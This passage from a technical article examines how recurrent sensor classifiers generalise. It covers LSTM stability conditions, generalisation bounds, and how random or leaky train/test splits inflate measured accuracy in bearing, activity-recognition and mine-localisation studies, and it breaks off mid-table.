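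The condition uses the highest value each gate can ever reach. If the readings lie between −1 and 1, as the hidden state always does, the forget gate cannot exceed $\bar f=\sigma(\lVert[W_f\;U_f\;b_f]\rVert_\infty)$. The norm here is the largest row sum of absolute weights, including the bias. With $\bar i$ and $\bar o$ defined in the same way for the input and output gates, the LSTM is input-to-state stable if

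$$(1+\bar o)\,\bar f<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+\bar o)\,\bar i\,\lVert U_g\rVert_1<1,$$

where $\lVert U_g\rVert_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute weights. A developer can check this after training or enforce it as a constraint during training.

The condition is strict. A row sum of absolute values is never negative, so $\bar o$ is at least 0.5 and the forget gate must stay below 2/3. Keras's default forget-gate bias of 1 breaks this limit, since it puts $\bar f$ at 0.73 or higher. When the forget gate is below 2/3, less than 2% of a stored value remains after ten steps on the direct path from cell to cell. Some content can return through the candidate $g_t$, but the condition keeps the combined factor for both routes below 1. A tokamak alarm that takes a step every millisecond would therefore have difficulty retaining information about a one-second drift.

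The method suits slower plants better. Bonassi and colleagues tested it on a simulated tank where an alkaline stream neutralises an acid, sampled every 10 seconds, so ten steps cover 100 seconds. An LSTM with five cells, trained under the constraint, reproduced the acidity with a fit of 98% once the effect of a wrong starting state had passed. The limit implied by the stability property can be very loose, so they instead estimated the output range by simulating 2,964 random input sequences.

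Input-to-state stability is weaker than contraction. It limits the size of the state, but two runs with the same readings and different initial states could both stay within the limit without converging. Neither property guarantees correct scores, because a stable classifier can settle reliably on the wrong class.

### Training on short windows, running without a reset

Developers often train on short windows and set the hidden state to zero before each one. In operation they usually run the network without resets, because its scores are unreliable for a period after each reset. Whether this mismatch matters depends on how strongly the network contracts. Suppose the windows are 128 steps long, and compare a network that starts a window from zero with a copy that receives the same inputs but has already been running for a week. With $\lambda=0.95$, at most 0.14% of the difference between their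 hidden states remains at the end of the window, so the scores there are a fair guide to operation. With $\lambda=0.999$, as much as 88% can remain, and the week-old state may be unlike any that occurred in training.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this problem in language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The models they studied, Mamba and several relatives, use updates of the form $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$, with no tanh to limit the state. Several models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens became much worse at predicting tokens beyond that length.

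According to the unexplored states hypothesis, recurrent networks perform poorly on sequences longer than those they were trained on because they overfit to the states they reached in training. A network that always starts from a zero state and stops after a short sequence reaches only some of the states that occur in a long run. In one Mamba model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state values was nearly twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Longer training sequences reduced the problem, but more training on short ones made it worse. One model began to fail on long texts only after training on about 7.5 times as much data as a standard rule recommends for its size.

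To measure how much a model still depends on distant input, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu define effective remembrance:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t)=\tfrac12\sum_{v}\big|\,q(v\mid x_{0:T})-q(v\mid x_{t:T})\,\big|,$$

where $q(v\mid\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. The measure compares the prediction after the whole sequence with the prediction when the model starts from zero at position $t$. A value of 0 means that dropping everything before $t$ changes nothing, and a value of 1 means that it changes the prediction completely. The models that failed on long texts had high values even for very early $t$, so the first few tokens still had a strong influence thousands of tokens later.

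The remedy was to vary the starting state during a little extra training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared four ways of doing this on Mamba-2 models with 370 million, 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using only 100 extra training updates:

- Starting from random noise of a fixed size helped the smallest model slightly and the other two not at all.
- Noise with the same mean and variance as the states at the end of training sequences helped the two smaller models considerably, but not the largest.
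- Starting from the final state of an unrelated sequence, with a zero start 10% of the time, worked for all three on texts of 32,000 tokens.
- Truncated BPTT, which carries the state over between segments, worked about equally well.

With 500 extra updates, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens kept their accuracy on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. The methods worked better the more closely the starting states resembled those of a real long run, which supports the hypothesis. The training sequences did not have to be long. The gains were smaller in a task that required exact memory. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 characters got 27% of the characters right on sequences of 300, and starting from passed-on states raised this to 47%.

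These figures may not hold for a sensor classifier, because Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test LSTMs or GRUs, which have different updates. They also assume that inputs are statistically similar early and late in a sequence, which is reasonable for text but not for a machine that warms up and wears out. The cause of the failure still applies, since any recurrent network trained only from a zero state may later reach states it did not see in training. The remedy is easy to try. For a classifier that needs its memory, truncated BPTT on long traces is probably the better version, because the starting state then contains the real history of the same machine. Starting from a state taken from an unrelated trace mainly trains the network to tolerate old content.

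Effective remembrance is also easy to compute for an alarm, because with two classes it is the difference between two scores. If an alarm gives 0.7 after the full trace and 0.2 when it starts from a zero state two seconds before the end, effective remembrance is 0.5. An engineer can then look for an event in the older part of the trace that would justify the difference.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* that repeating the same update is not enough for a network to handle longer problems. They trained transformers to track five coloured balls as their owners swapped them in pairs. Some of the models applied the same block of layers once for each swap. Training used sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, and an answer counted as correct only if all five balls were right.

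| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One block, repeated | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| One block, repeated, with each input's absolute position | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Four wider blocks, repeated as a group | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Seven different blocks, each used once | 28.1% | 0.0% |

Both one-block models and the seven-block model answered every test sequence of 2 to 10 swaps correctly, so a perfect score at the training length did not predict which would work on longer sequences. On 40 to 80 swaps, even the best recurrent models were close to guessing. These networks are only loosely comparable to sensor classifiers because they repeat their computation over the whole sequence rather than reading one sample at a time. Still, the effect of absolute positions suggests that a classifier that receives the time since start-up as an input, or learns to count steps, may tie its decisions to the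 durations it saw in training.

### Plants with several stable regimes

During a long run, the plant itself can also move into a new pattern of behaviour. Some systems, such as power grids, can settle into any of several lasting patterns under the same settings, and a disturbance can push them from one to another. Each pattern is an attractor, and the starting conditions that lead to it form its basin of attraction. If all the training traces come from one basin, they may contain no information about the others.

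Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied networks that learn to simulate a system from recordings. They proved that if the system has several attractors and the model can represent any smooth law of motion, infinitely many models perfectly reproduce the basin of attraction that the training data came from but are wrong by at least a fixed amount elsewhere. This happens because the law of motion can be changed in the unseen region without altering any training trajectory.

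The Duffing oscillator behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Three common methods trained on data from one valley learned that valley but failed on the other, and more data from the first valley did not help. The same networks learned both valleys when the data covered both. A method that fits coefficients to a given list of mathematical terms did find the second valley from data on the first, but only if the list included the right cubic term. Correct knowledge of the physics can therefore replace some of the missing data.

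Retraining can also make a network less accurate in a regime it had already learned. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that reproduced both valleys and continued training them on data from only one. The error in that valley barely changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. The same could happen to a classifier that an operator updates every month on recent data, if the plant has spent the month in one regime.

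A network with a contraction factor below 1 always settles into the same state when its input is constant, so it cannot simulate a plant with two resting points. This limit matters less for a classifier, which doesn't need to store the regime itself because it keeps receiving new readings. But the training data still do not determine how it scores readings from a regime it has never seen.

The theorem allows many wrong models, but a training method may still produce a good one. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) give an example in *Learning Beyond Experience* using reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose recurrent weights are random and fixed, so that training only fits a linear output layer. They trained a 75-unit reservoir on ten Duffing trajectories that all ended in the same valley. Given the first ten observations of a new trajectory, it predicted which valley the ball would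 end in about as reliably as a reservoir trained on examples of both outcomes.

The reservoir's predictions depended on where the training trajectories started. The resting points lie about 3.2 units from the centre. The reservoir found the unseen resting point when the training starts covered a square reaching 10 units in each direction, but predicted one that does not exist when the square reached only 4 units. Adding more trajectories did not make up for a narrow range of starts. The wider range seems to have helped because trajectories that begin far from rest show how the system responds to large forces. For a real plant, this suggests keeping recordings of start-ups, shutdowns and disturbances in the training data rather than discarding them as atypical.

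A harder test used a pendulum above three magnets, where tiny differences in its starting state decide which magnet it ends up over. A reservoir with 2,500 units, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at one magnet, predicted the right magnet in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet. The reservoir also wrongly predicted that the pendulum would circle slightly around one of the two magnets where no training trajectory ended, instead of coming to rest.

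Norton and colleagues do not know why their networks generalise to unseen regimes. They suspect that the fitting method favours simple solutions, which happen to be right for these systems. Both systems are also symmetric, so the unseen regimes are mirror images or rotations of the one used for fitting. Industrial plants rarely have such symmetry. The experiments show that a network can generalise to an unseen regime, but they provide no way to predict whether a given network will do so.

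### What generalisation bounds can guarantee

Learning theory tries to give guarantees in advance, for a whole class of networks at once. A typical generalisation bound has the form

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\le\hat R+2\,\mathfrak R+3C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data. Here $\hat R$ is the average training loss, $C$ is the largest possible loss and $n$ is the number of independent training traces. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ measures how well networks of this kind could fit purely random labels on the same traces. If they could fit random labels well, a low training loss is weak evidence that they have learned anything real.

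Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a limit on $\mathfrak R$ for simple recurrent networks without biases. For a network with tanh units it is

$$\mathfrak R\le\frac{8\rho}{n}+\frac{72\,\rho\,d\,g}{n}\sqrt{3\ln(2d^2)}\;\ln(2rn),\qquad g=B_xB_VB_W\max\{c_t,\;B_Ub_t\}.$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is how steeply the loss can change with the network's outputs, and $d$ is the largest of the numbers of sensors, hidden units and outputs. $B_x$ limits the size of the readings. $B_U$, $B_V$ and $B_W$ limit the recurrent, output and input weights, each measured as the root of the sum of squares. The largest possible output is $r=B_xB_VB_Wc_t$. The length $t$ of the trace enters only through two sums,

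$$c_t=1+M+\dots+M^{t-1},\qquad b_t=1+2M+\dots+(t-1)M^{t-2},$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on $\lVert U\rVert$ and therefore also on the contraction factor. The value of $c_t$ shows how much depends on whether $M$ is below 1:

| $M$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | about 2.5 × 10⁴² |

When $M$ is below 1, the sums approach the fixed values $1/(1-M)$ and $1/(1-M)^2$, so the bound hardly changes as the trace gets longer. This is because the network forgets old readings. If it has lost nearly everything older than 100 steps, it is in effect a function of the last 100 readings, which is no more complicated on a long trace than on a short one. The drawback is that the network can barely use older readings. The bound also grows roughly in proportion to $d$, or roughly with the square root of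 the number of parameters if the network has more hidden units than sensors.

The bound can be uninformative even with 10,000 independent long traces. Suppose a network has 8 sensors, 32 hidden units and two classes, with $M=0.9$, $B_U=3$ and the other three limits equal to 1. Let the loss be at most 1 with $\rho=2$. Then $c_t=10$, $b_t=100$ and $g=300$. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.04, but the complexity term $2\mathfrak R$ is about 16,000, and an error probability can never exceed 1. Reducing the complexity term to 0.05 would take about 7 billion independent traces.

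Cheng and colleagues calculated their complexity limit for networks trained on three text datasets. Even without the constant factors, the values ranged from 8.4 to 22.9, although the loss cannot exceed 1. On average, their limit was 14% tighter than the next best one for tanh networks and 3% tighter for ReLU networks, which is a theoretical advance but far too small to matter here.

They also present the complexity as falling like $\log(n)/n$ with the number of traces, which would be faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of several earlier bounds. This is probably too optimistic. For tanh networks, they limit the norm of the hidden state over all $n$ traces together by $\sqrt{nd}$. If $B_x$ also has to cover all the traces together, it grows like $\sqrt n$, and the complexity falls only at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The figure of 16,000 in the example would then be about 100 times larger.

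An earlier bound, from *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Zhao, 2019), is somewhat better on the same example. It uses the fact that tanh keeps the hidden state bounded. Its complexity term is nearly independent of the trace length $t$ when $\lVert U\rVert$ is below 1, grows in proportion to $t$ at exactly 1, and grows only like $\sqrt t$ above 1. The best previous bound contained the factor $t^2\lVert U\rVert^t$ above 1. If the formula's unstated constant is 1, it gives 8.8 for the example network with traces of 1,000 steps, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 400 million traces.

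Ordinary training does not necessarily keep $\lVert U\rVert$ below 1. A language network that Chen and colleagues trained ended with a norm of 2.68, and over its 56 steps the factor $\lVert U\rVert^t$ in the older bound is about 10²⁴. Their version for LSTMs replaces $\lVert U\rVert$ with the largest value of

$$\lVert f_t\rVert_\infty+\lVert U_g\rVert\,\lVert i_t\rVert_\infty\lVert o_t\rVert_\infty,$$

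in which $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of a gate. Gates that are partly closed can therefore keep the factor below 1 even if $\lVert U_g\rVert$ is larger.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided exponential growth in the number of training examples by analysing the functions that gradient descent learns instead of all those the network could represent. They proved that a wide enough ReLU network learns certain smooth functions of earlier inputs from a number of examples that grows only polynomially, or nearly so, with sequence length. Their result holds even if the norm of the recurrent weight matrix exceeds 1 by a constant. But the theorem requires very wide networks, so it gives no usable error rate for a classifier with 32 hidden units.

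A classifier may work well even when its generalisation bound is too loose to be useful. The bounds of Chen and colleagues would hold even if the labels were unrelated to the readings, so they must cover far worse cases than a real plant. They give a reason to prefer smaller recurrent weights when two networks fit the data equally well, but a developer cannot use them to certify an error rate.

### Dependent data and the shared distribution

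In all these formulas, $n$ counts traces that must be independent of each other, though the steps within a trace can be dependent. A developer who cuts one recording into a million overlapping windows cannot set $n$ to a million, because neighbouring windows contain nearly the same information. Chen and colleagues describe the extension to dependent sequences as largely open.

Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, derive bounds for a single long stream of data. They require the stream to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and they require dependence to fade. Write $\ell(w,Z_t)$ for the loss of a model $w$ on the observation at time $t$, and $L(w)$ for its long-run average loss. For every model and every time there must be a limit

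$$\mathbb E\big[L(w)-\ell(w,Z_t)\;\big|\;\text{everything up to time }t-k\big]\le\phi_k$$

that does not increase as the gap $k$ grows. If $\phi_k$ is small, knowing the data up to $k$ steps ago barely helps to predict whether the present loss will be unusually low. Observations $k$ steps apart then behave almost as if they were independent.

The proof uses a game in which a second learner chooses a model at each step but sees each observation only after a delay of $k$ steps. The expected gap between test and training error is at most $\phi_k$ plus this learner's average regret, which is its extra loss compared with the trained model. A longer delay reduces $\phi_k$ but increases the regret, so the best delay is about as long as the dependence lasts.

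As a rough guide, if dependence lasts for $k$ observations, $n$ observations are worth about $n/k$ independent ones. A recording of a million windows in which dependence lasts for 1,000 windows is therefore worth about 1,000 independent windows. The last term in the earlier bound would then be 0.13 instead of 0.004, before allowing for the network's complexity.

This gets much worse when the plant has several stable regimes. If it typically stays in one regime for a month, readings taken weeks apart are still dependent. A year of data then amounts to roughly a dozen independent observations of the regime, even if it contains a billion sensor readings. If the plant slowly wears out, the stream is not stationary and the bound does not apply.

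The bounds for independent traces similarly assume that the traces in operation come from the same distribution as those in training. If they don't, even a very tight bound covers only operation that resembles the training data. Suppose a classifier is wrong 1% of the time in familiar conditions, and the plant spends 5% of its time in conditions that the training data did not include. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.95%, if the classifier is always right in the unfamiliar conditions, to 5.95%, if it is always wrong in them.

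## How the division into training and test data changes the measured accuracy

Accuracy measured on a test set is too high if the test data resemble the training data more closely than future data will. Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model during training, which can happen with sensor data even if nobody looks at a test label. The usual cause is a random split, which assigns windows to the training and test sets at random, regardless of which trace they come from. A grouped split keeps all the data from one machine, person, device or condition in the same set.

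### Overlapping windows

If each window contains $L$ samples and a new window starts every $s$ samples, two neighbouring windows share a fraction

$$\frac{L-s}{L}$$

of their samples. Windows $j$ places apart share $(L-js)/L$, until $js$ reaches $L$. Neighbouring windows of the EXL-50U alarm share 75%.

When windows of 30 samples are taken with a step of 1, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 samples, or 97%. Each test window has six others within three steps of it, and each of those shares at least 90% of its samples. If 70% of the windows are assigned to the training set at random, the chance that none of the six is in it is $0.3^6$, or about 0.0007. More than 99.9% of test windows therefore have a near-copy in the training set, almost always with the same label, so a network can score well by memorising the training windows.

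Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect with windows of this length. They used a recording from the NASA IMS (Intelligent Maintenance Systems) data, in which bearings on a test rig ran until one failed. They reduced the vibration signals to 3,999 rows of 16 features, such as average strength and peak height. Their network combined convolutional and recurrent branches. They kept the network and the raw data the same and changed the split:

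| Split | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows, then cut windows | 21.7% (one run) |
| Cut windows with a step of 1, then shuffle them | 99.9% ± 0.2 |
| Separate 16 chunks, then cut windows inside each | 13.0% ± 26.1 |
| Separate 44 smaller chunks, then cut windows inside each | 30.0% ± 15.5 |

The last three rows give the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. Shuffling the rows first produced windows that jumped between unrelated moments, and the network did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. The loss of time order probably does not fully explain the low accuracy, because the last row of each window, which sets the label, was intact. With 16 chunks, some classes were absent from the test set and some runs scored 0%. With 44 chunks, every class was present, but accuracy still ranged from 20% to 60% across runs.

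The 99.9% is clearly an artefact, but the 30% is not a reliable estimate either. Nobody measured when the bearing began to fail, so Shamim and colleagues derived the labels from position in the recording. In their final version, the first 55% of the rows are class 0, the next 25% class 1 and the rest class 2. The network was therefore learning how far through the recording a window lay, which can be inferred almost exactly from an overlapping window in the training data. The 30% is lower than the 55% or so that a classifier would get by ignoring the sensors and always outputting class 0. This may be partly because the decision to stop training was based on the network's second output, an estimate of remaining life, rather than on its classification accuracy. And because the data came from a single run to failure, no way of splitting them can show how well the classifier would do on another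 run.

Even when the training and test sets are made of separate chunks and share no rows, they can contain data from the same machine. Shamim and colleagues applied the same method to 100 simulated jet engines and reached 84% accuracy. Each engine has 206 rows on average and the chunks are 150 rows long, so most engines extend over at least two chunks. Because the chunks were assigned at random, many engines must have had data in both the training and test sets.

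### The same machine on both sides

Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, so if each bearing in a dataset has only one fault, a network can classify the fault by recognising the bearing.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, tested how much this matters. Earlier comparisons had trained a new model for each split, which left an ambiguity: a grouped split also leaves fewer bearings to train on, so accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Vieira and colleagues trained each model once and changed only the test set. Their network is convolutional, not recurrent, but a recurrent network could learn to recognise a bearing just as well. The table gives the AUC, averaged over fault types, for three public datasets when the network received the raw signal:

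| Test data | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Training bearings at another load, speed or fault severity | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Later part of the training recordings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On CWRU, a widely used dataset from Case Western Reserve University, each model was trained on only three recordings, one for each fault type, all at the same load. One model had a perfect AUC on the same three bearings at other loads. On bearings not used in training, its AUC was 0.948 for inner-ring faults, 0.787 for ball faults and 0.539 for outer-ring faults, the last barely better than guessing. These bearings also had faults of a different size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new fault size. The tests at other loads did not reveal either effect.

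Splitting the CWRU data by load leaks information from the training set into the test set, because the experimenters ran the same faulty bearings at every load, as Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024) explain in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*. A classifier trained at 1 and 2 horsepower and tested at 3 is tested under a new operating condition, but on bearings it was trained on. Rosa and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues in which accuracy was 95% with a split by load and 53% with a split by fault size, which puts different faulty bearings in the training and test sets. A split by speed has the same problem if the same machines ran at every speed.

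Even the split by fault size leaks a little information from the training set into the test set, because CWRU has only one pair of healthy bearings and Hendriks and colleagues needed healthy examples in both. Rosa and colleagues avoid this by classifying each fault type separately as present or absent. Bearings with other faults then serve as the negative examples in training, so the healthy pair can stay in the test set.

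These leaks are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing papers from 2025 and found that eight split their data at random, nine split by condition and one did not describe its split. All but one reported results of at least 97%. Chou, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring*, tried to avoid leakage and found that more careful splits lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 11.1 percentage points. But they split CWRU by load, so their best result there, 96.5%, probably depends partly on having the same bearings in the training and test data.

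The effect is smaller in human activity recognition. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, trained a network with convolutional layers and a bidirectional LSTM to recognise activities from a smartphone's motion sensors. On UCI-HAR, with 30 people and six activities, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores of all classes) was 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 when no person's data was in both the training and test sets. On KU-HAR, with 89 people and 18 activities, the same change of split lowered it from 0.894 to 0.801.

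Overlap cannot be the main reason for these gaps, because the KU-HAR windows do not overlap and the UCI-HAR windows overlap by half. The drop is probably smaller than for bearings because each person performs many activities, so recognising the person does not identify the activity. The Ottawa data fit this explanation. Each Ottawa bearing was healthy in one recording and faulty in two others. Including bearings from the training data in the test set raised the AUC by only 0.03, although they made up only part of that test set.

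A random split can also hide how much accuracy varies between people. On KU-HAR, the standard deviation of macro-F1 across the five test sets was 0.031 with random splits and 0.107 with grouped ones. For a medical alarm, that spread may matter more than the average, because each patient depends on how accurate the alarm is for them.

### Shortcuts that identify the session

A grouped split can also leak if the groups share something that predicts the label. In *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Temporal Deep Learning*, Eacuello, Prasad and Sodhi (2026) classified what a small computer-controlled milling machine was doing, including whether it was running with a damaged spindle drive. They kept each of the 120 recordings on one side of the split, but had made them on two days, and some of the nine classes came mostly from one day. The air pressure was about 100.0 kPa on one day and 101.5 kPa on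 the other, and varied by only about 0.05 kPa within a class. In a standard test of differences between groups, the variance in pressure between classes was more than 2,000 times the variance within them, a far higher ratio than for any vibration sensor.

Air pressure is unrelated to the state of the spindle, but a classifier can use it to infer the day of recording and so narrow down the class. When Eacuello and colleagues removed the pressure readings, the accuracy of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell from 95.7% to 91.1%, while that of a plain LSTM fell only from 92.7% to 92.5%. Accuracy varied by 5 to 12 points between test sets, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Holding out a whole day would not have solved the problem, because the training set would then have had few or no examples of some classes. The problem has to be solved during data collection, by recording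 every class on every day or by randomising the order in which the classes are recorded.

The recording time can be a shortcut in the same way. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (Kang, 2026) examines a dataset that pairs photographs of greenhouse crops with series of climate readings. The 5,767 images share only 780 distinct series, and nearly every shared series belongs to a single day and a single disease. In one published study's split, 91.9% of the test images had a sensor series that also occurred in the training set. A random forest given only the date and time reached a macro-F1 of 0.910 on that split, compared with the 0.904 that the study had reported for a network using both images and sensor readings. Both scores are too high because nearly a third of the test images were also in the training set.

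Kang then drew new splits. A classifier using only the sensor readings scored 0.885 with a random split and 0.653 when each series was entirely in either the training or the test data. The score of the classifier using only the date and time fell from 0.899 to 0.595. The difference between the two classifiers was within the uncertainty on both splits.

Engineers can run the same check on machine data with little effort by training a small classifier on the recording time alone. The check is especially useful if the faulty traces come from one test campaign and the healthy ones from another. If the recording time predicts the label about as well as the sensor signals do, high accuracy on those signals is no evidence that they reveal the machine's state. Poor accuracy from the recording time alone is only mildly reassuring, because differences in the sensor device or its mounting could still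 indicate the label.

### How many independent examples a test set contains

Even without leakage, a test set's effective sample size can be much smaller than its number of windows. Suppose the test set has $N$ windows from $K$ machines, with $m=N/K$ from each, and that errors on different machines are independent. Let $e$ be 1 if the classifier gets a window wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $e$. The intra-machine correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors on two windows from the same machine.

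The variance of the average error $\bar e$ contains $N$ variances and, because each window has $m-1$ companions from its own machine, $N(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{N^2}\big[N\sigma^2+N(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

With $n$ independent windows the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

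$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 10,000 windows from 12 machines, $m$ is about 833. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the denominator is about 251, so the 10,000 windows provide about as much information as 40 independent examples. At a measured accuracy of 95%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.4 percentage points if the windows are treated as independent, but roughly ±7 points with 40 examples.

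Longer recordings add little, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $K/\rho$ as $m$ grows. That limit is 40 here, so another million windows from the same 12 machines would barely raise $n_{\text{eff}}$, while 12 more machines would double it. The earlier rule of dividing the number of observations by the length of the dependence applies when dependence fades with time, but dependence caused by a machine's peculiarities may not fade.

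Developers rarely know $\rho$, and 12 machines are too few to estimate it well. It is simpler to compute the accuracy for each machine separately and divide the standard deviation of those accuracies by $\sqrt{K}$, which gives a standard error directly if the machines have similar numbers of windows. The separate accuracies also show whether one machine accounts for most of the errors. In one test by Vieira and colleagues, up to 240 test windows came from only 24 recordings. Their curves of detection rate against false-alarm rate rose in visible steps because windows from the same recording received nearly the same score.

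### Choosing a split

The split should reproduce whatever will be new in operation. In practice this means the following steps:

1. Choose the unit of independence. If maintenance crews will replace bearings, it is the bearing; for an activity tracker it is the person, and for the phone that locates its user in a mine it may be the phone. If the classifier will stay on the machine that supplied its training data, the unit can be a period of time, with earlier periods for training and later ones for testing.
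2. Assign whole units to the training and test sets before cutting any windows. With a split by time, leave a gap at the boundary that is at least as long as a window, and longer if the signals change slowly.
3. Fit all preprocessing on the training units only. This includes the scaling of each signal, the values that fill gaps and the choice of features. Some developers balance the classes by creating artificial examples that blend existing ones, and doing this before the split mixes test windows into the training data.
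4. Leave one condition out at a time. With four loads, train on three, test on the fourth and repeat until each load has been the test load once. Report all four results, because an average can hide a load at which the classifier fails. If the same machines ran at every load, hold out machines as well, so that both the machine and the load are new in the test.
5. Nest the tuning. Choose the network size, the learning rate and the alarm threshold on a second grouped split inside the training units, and use the outer test units only for the final score.

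Nesting takes a lot of computation. With 12 machines held out in turn, five inner splits and ten candidate settings, the developer trains 600 networks, plus 12 final ones. This is usually feasible for a recurrent network with a few thousand weights. Pebrianto avoided most of this computation by fixing the settings in advance and using a single inner split by person to decide when to stop training. Vieira and colleagues tuned on a few splits and took the final score from 100 others, but the same bearings appear in both, so the tuning and scoring data are not fully separate.

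Splitting by the strictest unit is sometimes impractical. Kang also used a second dataset, from 24 farms. When whole farms were held out, no test image shared its sensor readings with a training image, but only 72.6% of the test images showed a combination of crop, plant part and disease that was in the training data. A low score could then mean only that the model had never seen the disease on that crop. For the main experiment, Kang held out dates instead, which kept every combination in the training data but let 7.2% of the test images share their readings with a training image. For a safety-critical classifier, it seems better to report the results of both splits, since combinations missing from the training data may also occur in operation.

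The choice of split can change which model looks best. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted an icebreaker's fuel consumption from 3.88 million readings taken one second apart. The models were not recurrent and predicted a quantity rather than a class, but the readings have the same dependence on their neighbours. With a random split, two tree-based models reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When trained on earlier data and tested on later data, they scored −0.36 and −0.10, while simple linear models improved. A developer relying on the random split would have chosen the wrong model for future voyages. Chittamuru and colleagues explain that a random split measures how well a model interpolates within operating regimes it has already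 seen.

A random split of windows is legitimate when the windows are independent and come from the same population as the operational data, for instance one window from each of several thousand machines. It also suits tasks that are themselves interpolation, such as filling in missing labels in existing recordings. It can help detect programming errors too, because a network that fails even when its training set contains near-copies of the test windows probably has a fault in its code or its labels. Monitoring the same machine in future is not a sufficient reason to use a random split, since future windows will have no near-copies in the training data. The EXL-50U alarm stayed on the same tokamak, but its false-alarm rate in live operation was more than twice the rate on shuffled shots.

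## Why training and validation curves say little about robustness

A learning curve plots accuracy or loss against training epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. After epoch $e$ the network has weights $w_e$, and the training program computes

$$\hat L_{\text{train}}(e)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{train}}\ell(w_e;x_i,y_i),\qquad \hat L_{\text{val}}(e)=\frac1m\sum_{i\in\text{val}}\ell(w_e;x_i,y_i).$$

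Each point on a training or validation curve is one average over a fixed set of windows. The validation curve estimates how well the network handles new windows from the same source as the validation set. If the windows were split at random, the validation set comes from the same machines and recording days as the training set.

Learning curves are good at revealing three problems with training:

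- In underfitting, both losses level off at a high value. The network may be too small, the inputs badly scaled or the gradients vanishing.
- In overfitting, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises. Accuracy can stay flat meanwhile, because the network is only becoming more confident in answers that were already wrong.
- In divergence, the loss jumps or grows without limit, usually because the learning rate is too high or the gradients explode.

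A random split of overlapping windows can hide even overfitting, because memorising the training data then improves both curves.

A smooth training or validation curve means that each epoch's weight updates changed the average loss or accuracy only slightly. Robustness depends on how the network's scores change when the sensor readings change and the weights stay fixed. A lower learning rate or a larger validation set will usually smooth the curve without making the network more robust.

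During a single training run, a model can also improve on familiar data without improving on other data. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a model's F1 score and its perplexity, a measure that rises with the loss, improved together on data like the training data, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the saved versions of the model showed no such pattern, and the version with the highest accuracy there had one of the worst perplexities.

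### An LSTM in two mines

The most direct evidence on recurrent sensor classifiers comes from Platte and colleagues, whose LSTM locates a smartphone user in a mine from magnetic distortions about as large as the error of the phone's sensor. The team walked a 1.2 km route in a historic silver mine with three phones and a 1.5 km route in a former uranium mine with five. They divided the routes into segments and counted each walking direction separately, which gave 95 classes in the silver mine and 40 in the uranium mine. They used a total of 7,003 training runs.

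In the silver mine they trained 112 configurations under each of three splits. A configuration is one choice of inputs, window length, network size and other settings. The table gives the median over these 112 and the best result from all the runs in each mine:

| Validation data | Median macro precision, silver mine | Best, silver mine | Best, uranium mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
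| Unseen phone | 0.797 | 0.954 | 0.826 |
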